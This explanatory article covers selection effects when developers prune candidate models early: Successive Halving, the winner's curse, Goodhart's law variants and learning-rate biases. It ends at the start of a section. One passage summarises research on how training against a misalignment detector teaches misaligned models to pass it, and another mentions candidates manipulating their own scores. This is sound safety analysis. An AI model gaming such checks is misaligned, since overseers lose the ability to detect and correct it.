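# Selection effects when learned filters prune candidate models early

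## How early pruning works

Early pruning is a way to save computing power in machine learning. Developers start many versions of a system, score them all partway through, and stop the ones that score badly. Each version is called a candidate, and the candidates that continue are called survivors. A candidate can be almost anything that developers make in bulk, such as a training run with particular settings, a checkpoint (a saved copy of a half-trained network), a network design, a policy (the rule by which a robot or game-playing program picks its actions), or an agent (a language model plus the software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks).

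Developers prune early mostly to save money. They will use one or a few of the candidates, and the rest exist only to give them a choice. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' research computing went into the training runs behind released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Much of that is unrelated to candidate pools, and the estimates are rough, but they give an idea of how much computing goes into work that is never released.

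Training every candidate fully is sometimes impossible. In neural architecture search, where software designs the network, White, Safari and colleagues (2022, *Neural Architecture Search*) put the number of possible designs in one well-known search space at 10^35. Developers in this field rely on quick estimates of how well a design would perform instead of training each one fully.

Developers also use pruning in hyperparameter search, where they look for good values of the settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. Population-based training replaces weak runs with altered copies of strong ones during training. Developers also filter outputs or partial solutions with a reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgements to predict how good an output is. Self-modifying agents produce many variants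 by rewriting their own code, and need a score to choose which variants to build on. In alignment screening, developers test models for behaviour that goes against their intentions and discard the ones that fail.

In all of these settings, the developer wants a finished candidate that performs well, for example by being accurate on new data or behaving well in use, but prunes using a score measured before the candidate is complete. The, survivors are therefore the candidates that look good early, which may not be the ones that would turn out best. Sometimes they are the same candidates, and then pruning does little harm.

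### The parts of a pruning system

*Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) describes the usual pruning loop in general form. At chosen moments, the system pauses every active run, uses its early score to predict how well it will perform, ranks the runs by that prediction, stops a fixed share from the bottom, and lets the rest continue.

Even calculating the early score requires a choice. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, performance fluctuates and there is more than one way to identify a run's best policy so far. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this choice may change which runs get the remaining computing time.

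The predictor is easy to overlook because many systems have no separate software for prediction. Developers who rank runs by current accuracy are still predicting that the current order will be the final order. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, call this assumption a notable weakness because it fails for slow starters, which are runs that look poor at first but would have ended up on top.

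Google's cloud service can prune runs by comparing current measurements or by predicting final results. Under the median rule in Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, the service stops a run if its best value so far is below the median of what completed runs had averaged by the same point. Under the decay-curve rule, it fits a statistical model to the completed runs and the current run's measurements so far, forecasts the final value, and requests a stop if the run is very unlikely to beat the best result yet. Both rules are learned filters if the term broadly covers any trained predictor, or any rule fitted to past results, whose output decides which candidates continue. The median rule can fail because even an accurate current measurement may be a poor guide to the end of training. The decay-curve rule can allow for slow starters, but only if the completed runs resemble the new ones.

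The cut-off can be a rank (the top quarter) or a threshold. It sets the retention rate, the share of candidates that survive one round. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) describes a threshold scheme for choosing among scaffolds, the software around a language model that turns it into an agent. Each new scaffold is first tested on 20% of the items, and only a scaffold that would place in the top 25% is tested on the rest.

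In the simplest case, the surviving candidates continue from where they were. Population-based training copies them, while other systems, such as Google DeepMind's program-search system AlphaEvolve, modify them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve picks some of the better-scoring programs and passes them to a language model, which writes altered versions. The system then scores these versions, and the higher-scoring ones become the basis for the next generation.

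Stopped candidates usually do not resume training. Stopping one that would have finished among the best is a false rejection, and in ordinary use nobody finds out, because nobody trains that candidate to the end.

### Successive Halving and Hyperband

The best-known pruning scheme is Successive Halving. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied it to hyperparameters after other researchers had proposed it for a related statistical problem. The scheme gives every candidate a small budget, scores them all, discards the worse half, and gives the rest a larger budget, repeating until one is left. The fraction can vary. The example below starts with 64 runs, keeps a quarter each time, and measures the budget in epochs (full passes through the training data).

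| Round | Runs | Each run reaches | Epochs added in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 epoch | 64 × 1 = 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 epochs | 16 × 3 = 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 epochs | 4 × 12 = 48 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 epochs | 1 × 48 = 48 |

The scheme takes 208 epochs in total, about 5% of the 4,096 needed to train all 64 runs for 64 epochs. This assumes that the system saves each run and resumes it later. If survivors had to start from scratch every round, the total would be 256 epochs, or about 6%. The saving comes from the first cut, which stops 48 of the 64 runs after one sixty-fourth of their training.

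When is it safe to cut that early? Jamieson and Talwalkar's analysis gives a neat answer. Suppose the score is a loss, a measure of error, so lower is better. Two runs will end at losses ν₁ and ν₂, with ν₁ the better, and after t steps of training neither is further than γ(t) from its own final value. Then the current order is certain to be the final order as soon as

γ(t) < (ν₂ − ν₁) / 2.

If two runs will end with losses of 0.20 and 0.30, comparing them is safe once each is less than 0.05 from its final loss. Runs therefore need more training before they can be told apart if their final losses are close or if they settle slowly. But γ is unknown. All we know in advance is that the losses settle eventually, possibly arbitrarily late. Jamieson and Talwalkar therefore conclude that an early score can never strictly rule a run out or prove that it is the best. They show that Successive Halving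 returns the best run if the budget is large enough, but the required budget depends on γ and on the gaps between final losses, which are unknown until the runs have finished.

With a fixed training budget, a developer must choose between many runs with a very short first round and few runs with a longer one. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids this choice by trying several splits. In its worked example, the longest run is 81 epochs and each round keeps a third of the candidates. Hyperband first runs Successive Halving on 81 candidates, training each for one epoch before the first cut. It then starts again with 27 new candidates that get 3 epochs each, then 9 that get 9, then 6 that get 27. Finally, it trains 5 candidates for the full 81 epochs without pruning. This takes roughly five times the work of a single pass, but the developer does not have to guess how long the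 first round should be.

The results suggest that the best split would have been hard to guess, because how much can be learned from a short first round depends on the problem. When Li and colleagues tuned a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the second most aggressive of the five splits did best, and Hyperband came close. On two other image collections, the most aggressive split beat every other method by a wide margin.

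All runs in a round must finish before the cut, so one slow machine delays the others. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, removed the wait with a variant called ASHA, which promotes a run as soon as it ranks in the top fraction of those scored so far. As more scores arrive, roughly √n of the first n runs turn out to have been promoted by mistake, or about 100 in 10,000. ASHA has become a standard tool, and *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that it often does much better in practice than the versions that wait.

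Early pruning can ration money spent on testing instead of training time. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) used Successive Halving this way to choose among 34 recorded runs of software-repair agents. They aimed to pick, four times out of five, an affordable agent whose accuracy they could not statistically distinguish from that of the best affordable one. Successive Halving achieved this for 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent on every task. The aim was lenient because, with only 48 tasks, a $34.16 run still qualified despite scoring 14.6 percentage points below the $170.78 leader. The advantage shrank when the aim was to find the exact best agent or when the cost of each test was unknown beforehand.

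An important difference from the 64-run example is that a network will keep changing after its first epoch, whereas an agent that has passed 5 of its first 10 tests is already complete. The agent's early score is a small sample of its full score, and if the tests come in random order, its only error is sampling error. Measuring the network more carefully after one epoch removes sampling error but leaves the larger uncertainty about how the network will change.

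### Learning curves, data splits and rank correlation

A learning curve plots a candidate's performance against the amount of training it has had. Early pruning uses the first part of each curve to predict the candidate's final performance. Some curves cross after the cut, which changes the ranking, so the system can stop a run that would have outperformed one it kept.

The performance on the curve should be measured on data that the network did not learn from, because a network can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Developers therefore divide their data. The Hyperband experiments split one collection of 60,000 small photographs into 40,000 for training data, used to adjust the weights, 10,000 for validation data, used to score the candidates, and 10,000 for test data, used to check the final choice. Separate test data is necessary because choosing among candidates is itself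 a way of fitting to the validation data, so the winner among many may owe some of its score to a lucky match with those particular 10,000 photographs.

A learned filter also requires dividing the candidates into separate groups. Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, trained predictors of future accuracy on the full histories of one group of networks, chose between predictors using a second group, and tested the pruning on a third. If the same networks had appeared in all three groups, the predictors could have succeeded by memorizing those networks' outcomes.

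Researchers judge an early ranking by its rank correlation with the final one. A common measure is Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of all candidate pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

Städeli and colleagues measured this on 192 image-recognition networks of different widths (18,336 pairs), each trained for 100 epochs. At epoch 10, τ between the current ranking and the final one was 0.814, which means (ignoring ties) that about 9% of pairs were in the wrong order. By epoch 50, τ had fallen to 0.551, or about 22% of pairs, and it recovered only towards the end. A developer who pruned these networks at epoch 50 would have had a worse ranking than one who pruned at epoch 10.

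Kendall's τ counts every pair equally, although swapping two poor candidates does no harm and a single swap across the cut-off can remove the best candidate in the pool. A more direct measure is the best-survivor gap, which is the final score of the best candidate in the original pool minus that of the best survivor. The gap is zero if the best candidate survives. Computing it requires training the stopped candidates to the end as well, so researchers mostly do this on recorded runs.

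### Selecting and training

Pruning uses a score to choose among existing candidates, whereas training against the score adjusts a network's weights to raise it. The two can give very different results, though they are easy to confuse because both "optimise" the same number.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, gives a numerical example. Suppose that only 10% of the models a developer knows how to train are aligned, meaning that they behave as intended, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who trains models one at a time, discarding those that fail until one passes, therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model.

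Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training, and that a tiny change to the weights is enough to turn a fail into a pass. Training will probably find that change. Nearly every model then passes, including the misaligned ones, and the chance of getting an aligned one stays at about 10%. The 50% follows from the numbers, but the 10% is a judgement about how training would go, as the post says. The post illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, and the money goes to the first passer-by with a translation app.

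How far this applies to real pruning is debatable. The 50% figure depends heavily on the starting numbers. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter objected that alignment methods probably succeed or fail together, in which case discarding one model and trying another gains little. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the clean division, arguing that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment and that developers do better to train on some of these and hold others in reserve.

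Real searches also fall somewhere between selection and training, because developers rarely draw each new candidate at random and instead try something similar to what scored well. Successive Halving stays close to pure selection, since it only lets survivors continue. AlphaEvolve builds each generation of programs from the high scorers of the last, so the score affects which programs get made as well as which are kept. After many generations, this process has much in common with training against the score.

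## What selection on an imperfect score does to survivors

Animal breeders have long faced a version of the pruning problem. They want parents with good genes but can only measure how the animals perform, so they keep the top few performers. The arithmetic they use to predict the next generation also predicts how good a filter's survivors will be, as long as the score and the target have a simple relationship.

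### The basic model

Measure each candidate's score and target in standard deviations from the pool's average, so that an average candidate has 0 on both. Assume that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that their correlation is r, which is 1 if the score reveals the target exactly and 0 if it reveals nothing. Then

target = r × score + remainder,

where the remainder averages zero and is unrelated to the score. The developer selects on the score alone, so the remainder still averages zero among the survivors. Their average target is therefore r times their average score.

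Breeders call that average score the selection intensity, i. It equals the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share of candidates kept. For the top 10% of a very large pool, the height is 0.1755 and i is 1.755. Small pools have a slightly lower i because they contain fewer extreme candidates. *Selection Theory*, lecture notes from the University of New England in Australia, gives 1.73 for 10 out of 100. The table applies the model to 100 candidates, and its figures for the chance that the best one survives are approximate.

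| Kept | i | Average target, r = 0.5 | Best candidate survives, r = 0.5 | Average target, r = 0.8 | Best candidate survives, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.73 | 0.87 | 49% | 1.38 | 86% |
| 25 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 74% | 1.01 | 97% |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 92% | 0.63 | over 99% |

Even a mediocre score raises the survivors' average quality considerably. With r = 0.5 and 10 of 100 candidates kept, the typical survivor is better than about 81% of the original pool. The score is much less reliable at keeping the best candidate. The best of 100 has a target of about 2.5 on average, so at r = 0.5 its expected score is 1.25, just below the cut-off of 1.28, and it survives about half the time. At r = 0.8 its expected score is 2.0, so it can score somewhat lower than expected and still survive.

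Converting Kendall's τ to r under this model gives an r of about 0.96 at epoch 10 and 0.76 at epoch 50 for the image-recognition networks that Städeli and colleagues ranked.

### The winner's curse

At r = 0.5, the 10 survivors have an average score of 1.73 but an average target of 0.87, so half of their apparent lead was error. This effect, called the winner's curse, occurs because selection favours both good candidates and lucky ones, and higher scores are likely to contain more luck.

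Picking the top scorer inflates its score even when all the candidates are equally good. If 100 models each answer 50% of questions correctly, and each is tested on its own random set of 250 questions, chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 250), or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model will score about 58%, which is 8 points above its true accuracy. The test is unbiased, so a model picked before testing would score 50% on average.

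*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. Its example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest of the three averages 0.85. This gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value, the disappointment, shrinks when the options really differ, but more slowly than the original article reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for options spaced one standard deviation apart. At that spacing, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the average disappointment is only 0.07.

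The effect has about the predicted size in real systems. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model writes four new versions, and the system adopts the best one if it outscores the current version on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang compared the measured gain with the gain on 600 other questions. For changes adopted in the first round, before reuse of the questions could matter, the measured gain was too high by 9.1 points with 16 questions and 3.2 points with 64. Their formula for the winner's curse gives 9.0 and 3.8. The formula matches the results only on average and was several points off in some individual settings.

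Hu and Tang also show that requiring a candidate to beat the current version increases the bias. A rewrite that is truly worse than the current instruction by one standard error (the typical size of the measurement error) passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain exceeds its true gain by 1.53 standard errors on average, so it looks about half a standard error better than the current instruction.

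### Traits that nobody selected for

Selection can also spread a trait that the developer never measured and that does nothing for the target. To see how, write the score as

score = r × target + √(1 − r²) × error,

with the error scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and unrelated to the target. Now take a trait that is also unrelated to the target but has a correlation q with the error. Its correlation with the score is q√(1 − r²), and the argument used for the target gives

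average trait of survivors = i × q × √(1 − r²).

Suppose that an automated grader scores 100 chat assistants for accuracy but gives some extra credit for a confident tone, and that the confident assistants are no more accurate than the others. If r and q are both 0.5, the correlation between confidence and score is 0.43. The 10 highest-scoring assistants, which survive, are on average 0.87 standard deviations more accurate than the pool and 0.75 standard deviations more confident. About 80% of them are more confident than the median candidate. If r is 0.8 instead, the survivors are still 0.52 standard deviations more confident than the pool.

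Breeders also predict side effects, but with a different formula. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* multiplies the response in the selected trait by the genetic correlation between the two traits. A trait with no genetic link to the selected one should therefore stay where it is, even if it helped some animals score well, because pigs don't inherit a parent's luck in having a good pen. A trained model's confident tone is in its weights, so copying the model copies the tone. Only lasting causes of error spread this way, and a model's luck in getting easy questions isn't copied.

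A trait that correlates with quality can also mislead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to credit length itself, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. The danger is greater when a search creates new candidates, because it can pad answers without adding information. In a fixed pool where longer answers are better on average, choosing long ones still helps a little.

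### When harder selection stops helping

In the normal model, a tighter cut-off always raises the survivors' average target, with diminishing returns. Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, a table from a Dutch agricultural education site, gives an i of 1.755 for the top 10%, 2.665 for the top 1% and 3.367 for the top 0.1%. With r = 0.5, the average target rises from 0.88 to 1.33 to 1.68. But the score becomes less useful for ranking the survivors, because their scores lie in a narrow range. An r of 0.8 in the full pool drops to about 0.48 within the top 10%.

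All of this relies on very large errors being extremely rare. For example, suppose a pool has 10,000 agents whose scores equal their targets exactly, except for 100 agents of ordinary quality whose scores are raised by 10 standard deviations because they found a bug in the test. Keeping the top 1,000 selects those 100 and the best 900 of the rest, for an average target of 1.62. Keeping the top 100 selects only the agents with the bug, and the average target falls to zero. The correlation between score and target across the whole pool is 0.71, which would usually be considered good. With normally distributed errors and the same correlation, the top 100 would have had an average target of 1.89.

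Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They treat the score as the target plus an independent error and raise the cut-off without limit. If large errors become rare fast enough, as with the normal distribution, and the target has no upper bound, the survivors' average target also grows without limit. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare only slowly. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, the survivors' average target eventually returns to that of the unselected pool, because selection then finds only large errors.

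The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why the shape of the tail matters. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values beyond four standard deviations are also beyond five. Extremes are so rare that a very high score is most likely to come from a fairly good target combined with a fairly lucky error. With heavy tails, one enormous value is more likely than two large ones, so a very high score comes almost entirely from either the target or the error, whichever has the heavier tail.

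The decline can begin early. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a target limited to values between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. As the cut-off tightens, the survivors' average target value first rises, then falls sharply back to the pool's average. They suggest as a rule of thumb that the share kept should be no smaller than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation between score and target. Under this rule, a filter with a correlation of 0.9 should discard only about half of the candidates, and keeping just the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

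That rule is too strict for general use. It comes from cases with a bounded target and a very accurate score, and it would rule out cuts that clearly help when errors are normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give an example in which the target and the error both follow power laws, and selection becomes harmful only when the developer keeps about one candidate in four million. If the target has a heavier tail than the error, stricter selection makes the score a better guide. A commenter on Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* made a similar point about choosing charitable projects, noting that ordinary measurement error hardly matters if the best project is 10 standard deviations above average.

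In a deliberately simple simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang generated 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm and scored them with a model of users that underestimated how far people's tastes shift towards what they are shown. The score had a correlation of 0.8 with true user satisfaction, yet the top-scoring version achieved a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available version reached 56,539. In the normal model with the same correlation, the top scorer's true satisfaction would have been about 3.5 standard deviations above average. Because the simulation is so simple, it establishes only that such failures are possible.

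How heavy the tails are in practice is less clear. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. They had one score 16,000 responses from a chat model, and they fed random text to both. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but they had to infer the distribution of the errors from that of the rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that optimising hard against a reward model eventually lowers true quality, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

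### Errors that depend on the candidate

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and only the first resembles independent noise. Regressional Goodhart is the ordinary loss from an imperfect correlation, as when a basketball team recruits on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches candidates so unusual that the relationship between score and target no longer holds. Causal Goodhart occurs when the score rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, such as answer length. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a candidate manipulates its score.

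A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to its independence assumption because an expert's error can depend on what a research proposal contains. For example, an expert's opinion may be sound for ordinary proposals but worthless for one that contains extremely skilful manipulation.

Correlation between the target and the error does no special harm if both stay normally distributed. In that case, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, the average target still rises without limit, provided that the target varies more than the error. They call this outcome benign because the survivors keep improving even as the score gradually stops distinguishing between them. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the average target stalls below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. Their example of the strong form has a heavy-tailed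 error that tends to be largest where the target is lowest. Surprisingly, the average target in this example falls faster if the error's tail is somewhat lighter.

Selection can favor mediocre candidates even when the score's errors are neither heavy-tailed nor biased. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is exact for unusually good and unusually bad candidates, but has an error with a standard deviation of 2 for those within one standard deviation of average. The errors average zero at every level of quality. If the developer keeps every candidate that scores above 3, about 5% of the pool survives. Roughly 97% of the survivors are mediocre candidates whose errors raised their scores, and the average target value is only about 0.34, compared with about 2 for a perfect score with the same retention rate. A comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a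 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the general lesson that the top scorer can be a predictably wrong choice if some options are measured much less reliably than others.

Candidates can also share errors. An error that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged and matters only if the filter uses a fixed threshold. Errors shared within families do more harm. The UNE notes give the example of 100 animals from 10 families in which all siblings get the same estimate, so choosing 10 out of 100 amounts to choosing 1 out of 10. This lowers the selection intensity somewhat, but the larger problem is that the survivors may all have been chosen because of the same error. At r = 0.5, ten survivors with independent errors have about a 0.1% chance of being worse on average than the original pool. If the pool consists of ten families of ten identical copies, the chance is about 20%.

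### Shrinking, remeasuring and cutting less

The standard remedy for the winner's curse is to shrink each score towards the pool's average, shrinking less reliable scores more. If true quality has variance s², measurement error has variance e², and both are normally distributed, the best estimate keeps a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of each score's distance from the average. For the 100 identical models, s² is zero, so the fraction is zero and the winner's 58% shrinks to 50%.

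When all scores are equally reliable, shrinking them changes the developer's expectations but not the ranking, so the same candidates survive. Shrinking can change which candidates survive if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true accuracy in a pool averages 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. One agent scores 70% on 20 tasks, and another scores 64% on 500. The first score shrinks to about 53% and the second to about 62%, so the second agent now ranks higher.

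Hu and Tang found that shrinking improved the estimates but not the choices. With 16 questions, the winners' measured lead over the other rewrites was about 5 points too large on average, and shrinking brought it within 0.6 points of the truth. Over whole runs, an acceptance rule based on this correction ended 2.1 points below simply adopting the top scorer, and a rule that confirmed each winner on a separate half of the questions ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically clear. A stricter significance test did worse on a question-classification task, losing 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another, because it rejected too many real improvements. These runs reused the same questions every round, which causes other problems.

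Shrinking a score also requires some idea of how its errors are distributed. *Embedded Agency* considers regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat because Bayes' rule gives the correction once the probabilities are known. In the faulty-test example, a developer who knew about the bug would treat a score of 10 as evidence of the bug and expect an ordinary agent, but a developer who assumed normally distributed errors would shrink the score by half and still rank that agent first.

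Repeating a measurement reduces sampling error but not errors that recur every time. Testing the 100 identical models on 1,000 questions each instead of 250 would cut the winner's excess from 8 points to 4. But suppose the target has a variance of 1, a lasting quirk of the candidate that affects the score adds another 1, and sampling error adds 2, so that r is 0.5. Averaging four measurements raises r to 0.63, and no number of measurements can raise it above 0.71. Repetition also makes the filter select more strongly for the quirk, whose correlation with the score rises from 0.5 toward 0.71 too. The survivors therefore end up with more of the quirk than if they had been selected on a single measurement.

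Checking the estimate on separate data has the same limitation. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which treatments are randomly assigned, the model is fitted on one part of the data and evaluated on another, and its predictions are accurate on average. The model still recommends an extreme treatment, predicting roughly the best achievable outcome when the real outcome is zero. This happens because the model fits well where most of the data lie but badly at the one point the optimisation picks.

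A milder cut-off is cruder, but it does not require the developer to know what the errors look like. At r = 0.5, keeping 25 candidates instead of 10 raises the best one's chance of survival from 49% to 74%. In the example of the faulty test, the average target is 1.62 with the milder cut and zero with the stricter one. The drawbacks are more training, since two and a half times as many candidates continue, and a lower average among them. The extra candidates are useful only if the developer later judges them by something better than the early score. If the developer uses the same score to pick the final winner, keeping 25 instead of 10 does not change the result, because the top scorer is in both groups.

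## Why early rankings change before training ends

Even a perfectly measured early score can mislead if learning curves cross after the cut. One run may lead at the cut because it made its gains early, while another is making progress that doesn't yet show in its score.

Early rankings often change for systematic reasons. Settings such as the learning rate affect how soon a run shows progress, so the filter will often make the same error when the run is repeated with a different random seed. The models it keeps then tend to share settings that produce early gains.

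### Low learning rates look good early

A network usually learns from small random batches of data, so each update is partly noise. The loss is also much steeper in some directions of weight change than in others. With a high learning rate, the weights keep overshooting in the steep directions, which keeps the loss high, but they make good progress in the shallow ones. Lowering the rate immediately reduces the overshooting and the loss, but it also slows later progress in the shallow directions.

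Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analysed this trade-off in a simple model. In a direction with curvature h and learning rate α, and with the noise level they assumed, each step of the basic version changes the expected loss L to

(1 − αh)² × L + α²h²/2.

The first term is the remaining loss and the second is new noise. Suppose a model has one steep direction (h = 1) and one shallow direction (h = 0.01), each starting with a loss of 1. Run A uses a learning rate of 1 for 90 steps and 0.1 for the last 10, while run B uses 0.1 throughout. After 20 steps, A has a total loss of 1.17 and B has 1.00, so a filter would keep B. After 100 steps, A has a total loss of 0.25 and B has 0.85.

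Wu and colleagues ran a test with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. A greedy schedule, which always chose the settings that gave the lowest loss one step later, reached a final loss of 63.86. The best fixed settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the final loss reached 4.25 by keeping the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it. When they removed the noise, the greedy schedule did as well as the optimised one. They also proved that, without momentum, the greedy schedule is optimal when all directions are equally steep and equally noisy. The bias therefore requires both noise and uneven curvature, which they consider typical of neural networks.

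The same bias appeared in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a learning-rate schedule tuned for the best result at 100 steps than with one tuned for 20,000 steps. The gap in classification error was smaller. These experiments tuned the learning rate very thoroughly against the short-term score, so a filter choosing among a few dozen runs should show a weaker bias in the same direction. Population-based training is more exposed to the bias than such a filter because it can lower the learning rate repeatedly.

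One remedy is to lower the learning rate briefly before scoring. If run A's learning rate drops to 0.1 for ten steps after step 20, its loss falls to 0.74, against 0.97 for run B at the same point, and the filter now correctly keeps run A. Wu and colleagues saw a similar change in their larger model, where scores taken after 50 steps of decay favoured higher learning rates than scores taken without decay. The developer has to save a copy of each run before lowering the rate, so that the surviving runs can continue at their original rate.

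### Optimizers that lead in mid-training

An optimizer is the rule that turns information about the loss into weight updates. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and much of a model's final improvement can come then. This makes it risky to compare optimizers mid-training. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) warned of this problem for training methods in general. If one method finishes its schedule in 12 hours and another is halfway through a 24-hour schedule, comparing them at 12 hours puts the second at a disadvantage because its learning rate has not been lowered yet.

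Kaddour and colleagues therefore gave every method a schedule that ended with its time budget, but the ranking still depended on the budget. On an instruction-following test, a method that starts with a shallow network and duplicates its layers scored 38.9 against 34.2 for standard training with a 6-hour budget. With a 24-hour budget, it scored 38.9 against 39.5 for standard training.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimizers on language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each one carefully and found that loss curves could cross several times while the learning rate was falling. Changing one setting, such as weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), could make a run improve faster at first and then level off. They recommend comparing optimizers only at the end of training.

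Shorter runs that finish their schedules avoid unfinished decay, but their rankings can still be wrong for a longer run. When Wen and colleagues trained on roughly 20 to 80 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, the optimizer Muon did best. At 160 tokens per parameter, two other optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it.

Learning rate choices transfer better from short runs to long ones than optimizer choices do. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the best learning rate on runs of 2.1 billion tokens was still the best on runs eight times longer for most optimizers. A short run may therefore be better for tuning a given optimizer than for choosing between optimizers. Optimizer rankings also change with model size, batch size and schedule, according to Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*.

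### Warm-up costs early performance

Most language-model training begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. With a longer warm-up, the first steps are smaller and the model improves more slowly at first. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, showed that a longer warm-up can still produce a better model.

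In a noise-free version of the same model, each step multiplies the loss in a direction of curvature h by (1 − αh)², where α is the learning rate. When αh is close to 2, every step overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side. At αh = 1.99, a step removes only 2% of the loss. Halfway through the warm-up, when the learning rate is half its peak, αh is 0.995 and one step removes nearly all of the loss. A warm-up therefore clears errors that would persist at the full rate. It also slows progress in low-curvature directions, which is equivalent to losing about half the warm-up's steps.

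Random batches can also change early rankings, because large early steps move error from steep directions into shallow ones, where it takes a long time to disappear. In Topollai and Choromanska's two-direction example, the run with warm-up has the higher loss until step 25 and then settles at about a quarter of the other run's loss.

In experiments with models of 60 to 350 million parameters, runs with low peak learning rates needed little or no warm-up, regardless of how long they trained. At high peak rates, longer runs often needed longer warm-ups. The best 128,000-update runs warmed up for 30,000 to 50,000 updates, so a filter applied after 8,000 updates would have scored them long before they reached their peak learning rate.

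The same study also provides evidence that early rankings often hold. Topollai and Choromanska took runs with different warm-up lengths, let each finish its warm-up, and then lowered the learning rate to zero over 5,000 updates. They did this at five points in training for each of six peak learning rates. The best warm-up length before the decay was still the best afterwards in 22 of the 30 cases, and about 91% of all pairs of runs kept their order. When the best length changed, the new one was longer.

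Decay can reverse the order of optimizers, but it changed this ranking very little. A likely reason is that the runs in each comparison had the same optimizer and learning rate when decay began, so they probably had similar amounts of noise to lose. If so, mid-training scores are safer for comparing runs that differ only in their earlier training than for comparing runs that still use different learning rates or optimizers. Even then, the comparison is reliable only if training ends soon, because the best warm-up length can still change as training continues.

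### Scores before and after reinforcement learning

The ranking can also change when the next stage of training works differently. Developers often train reasoning models first on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Because the second stage takes a lot of compute, they may want to continue only with the model that scores best after the first.

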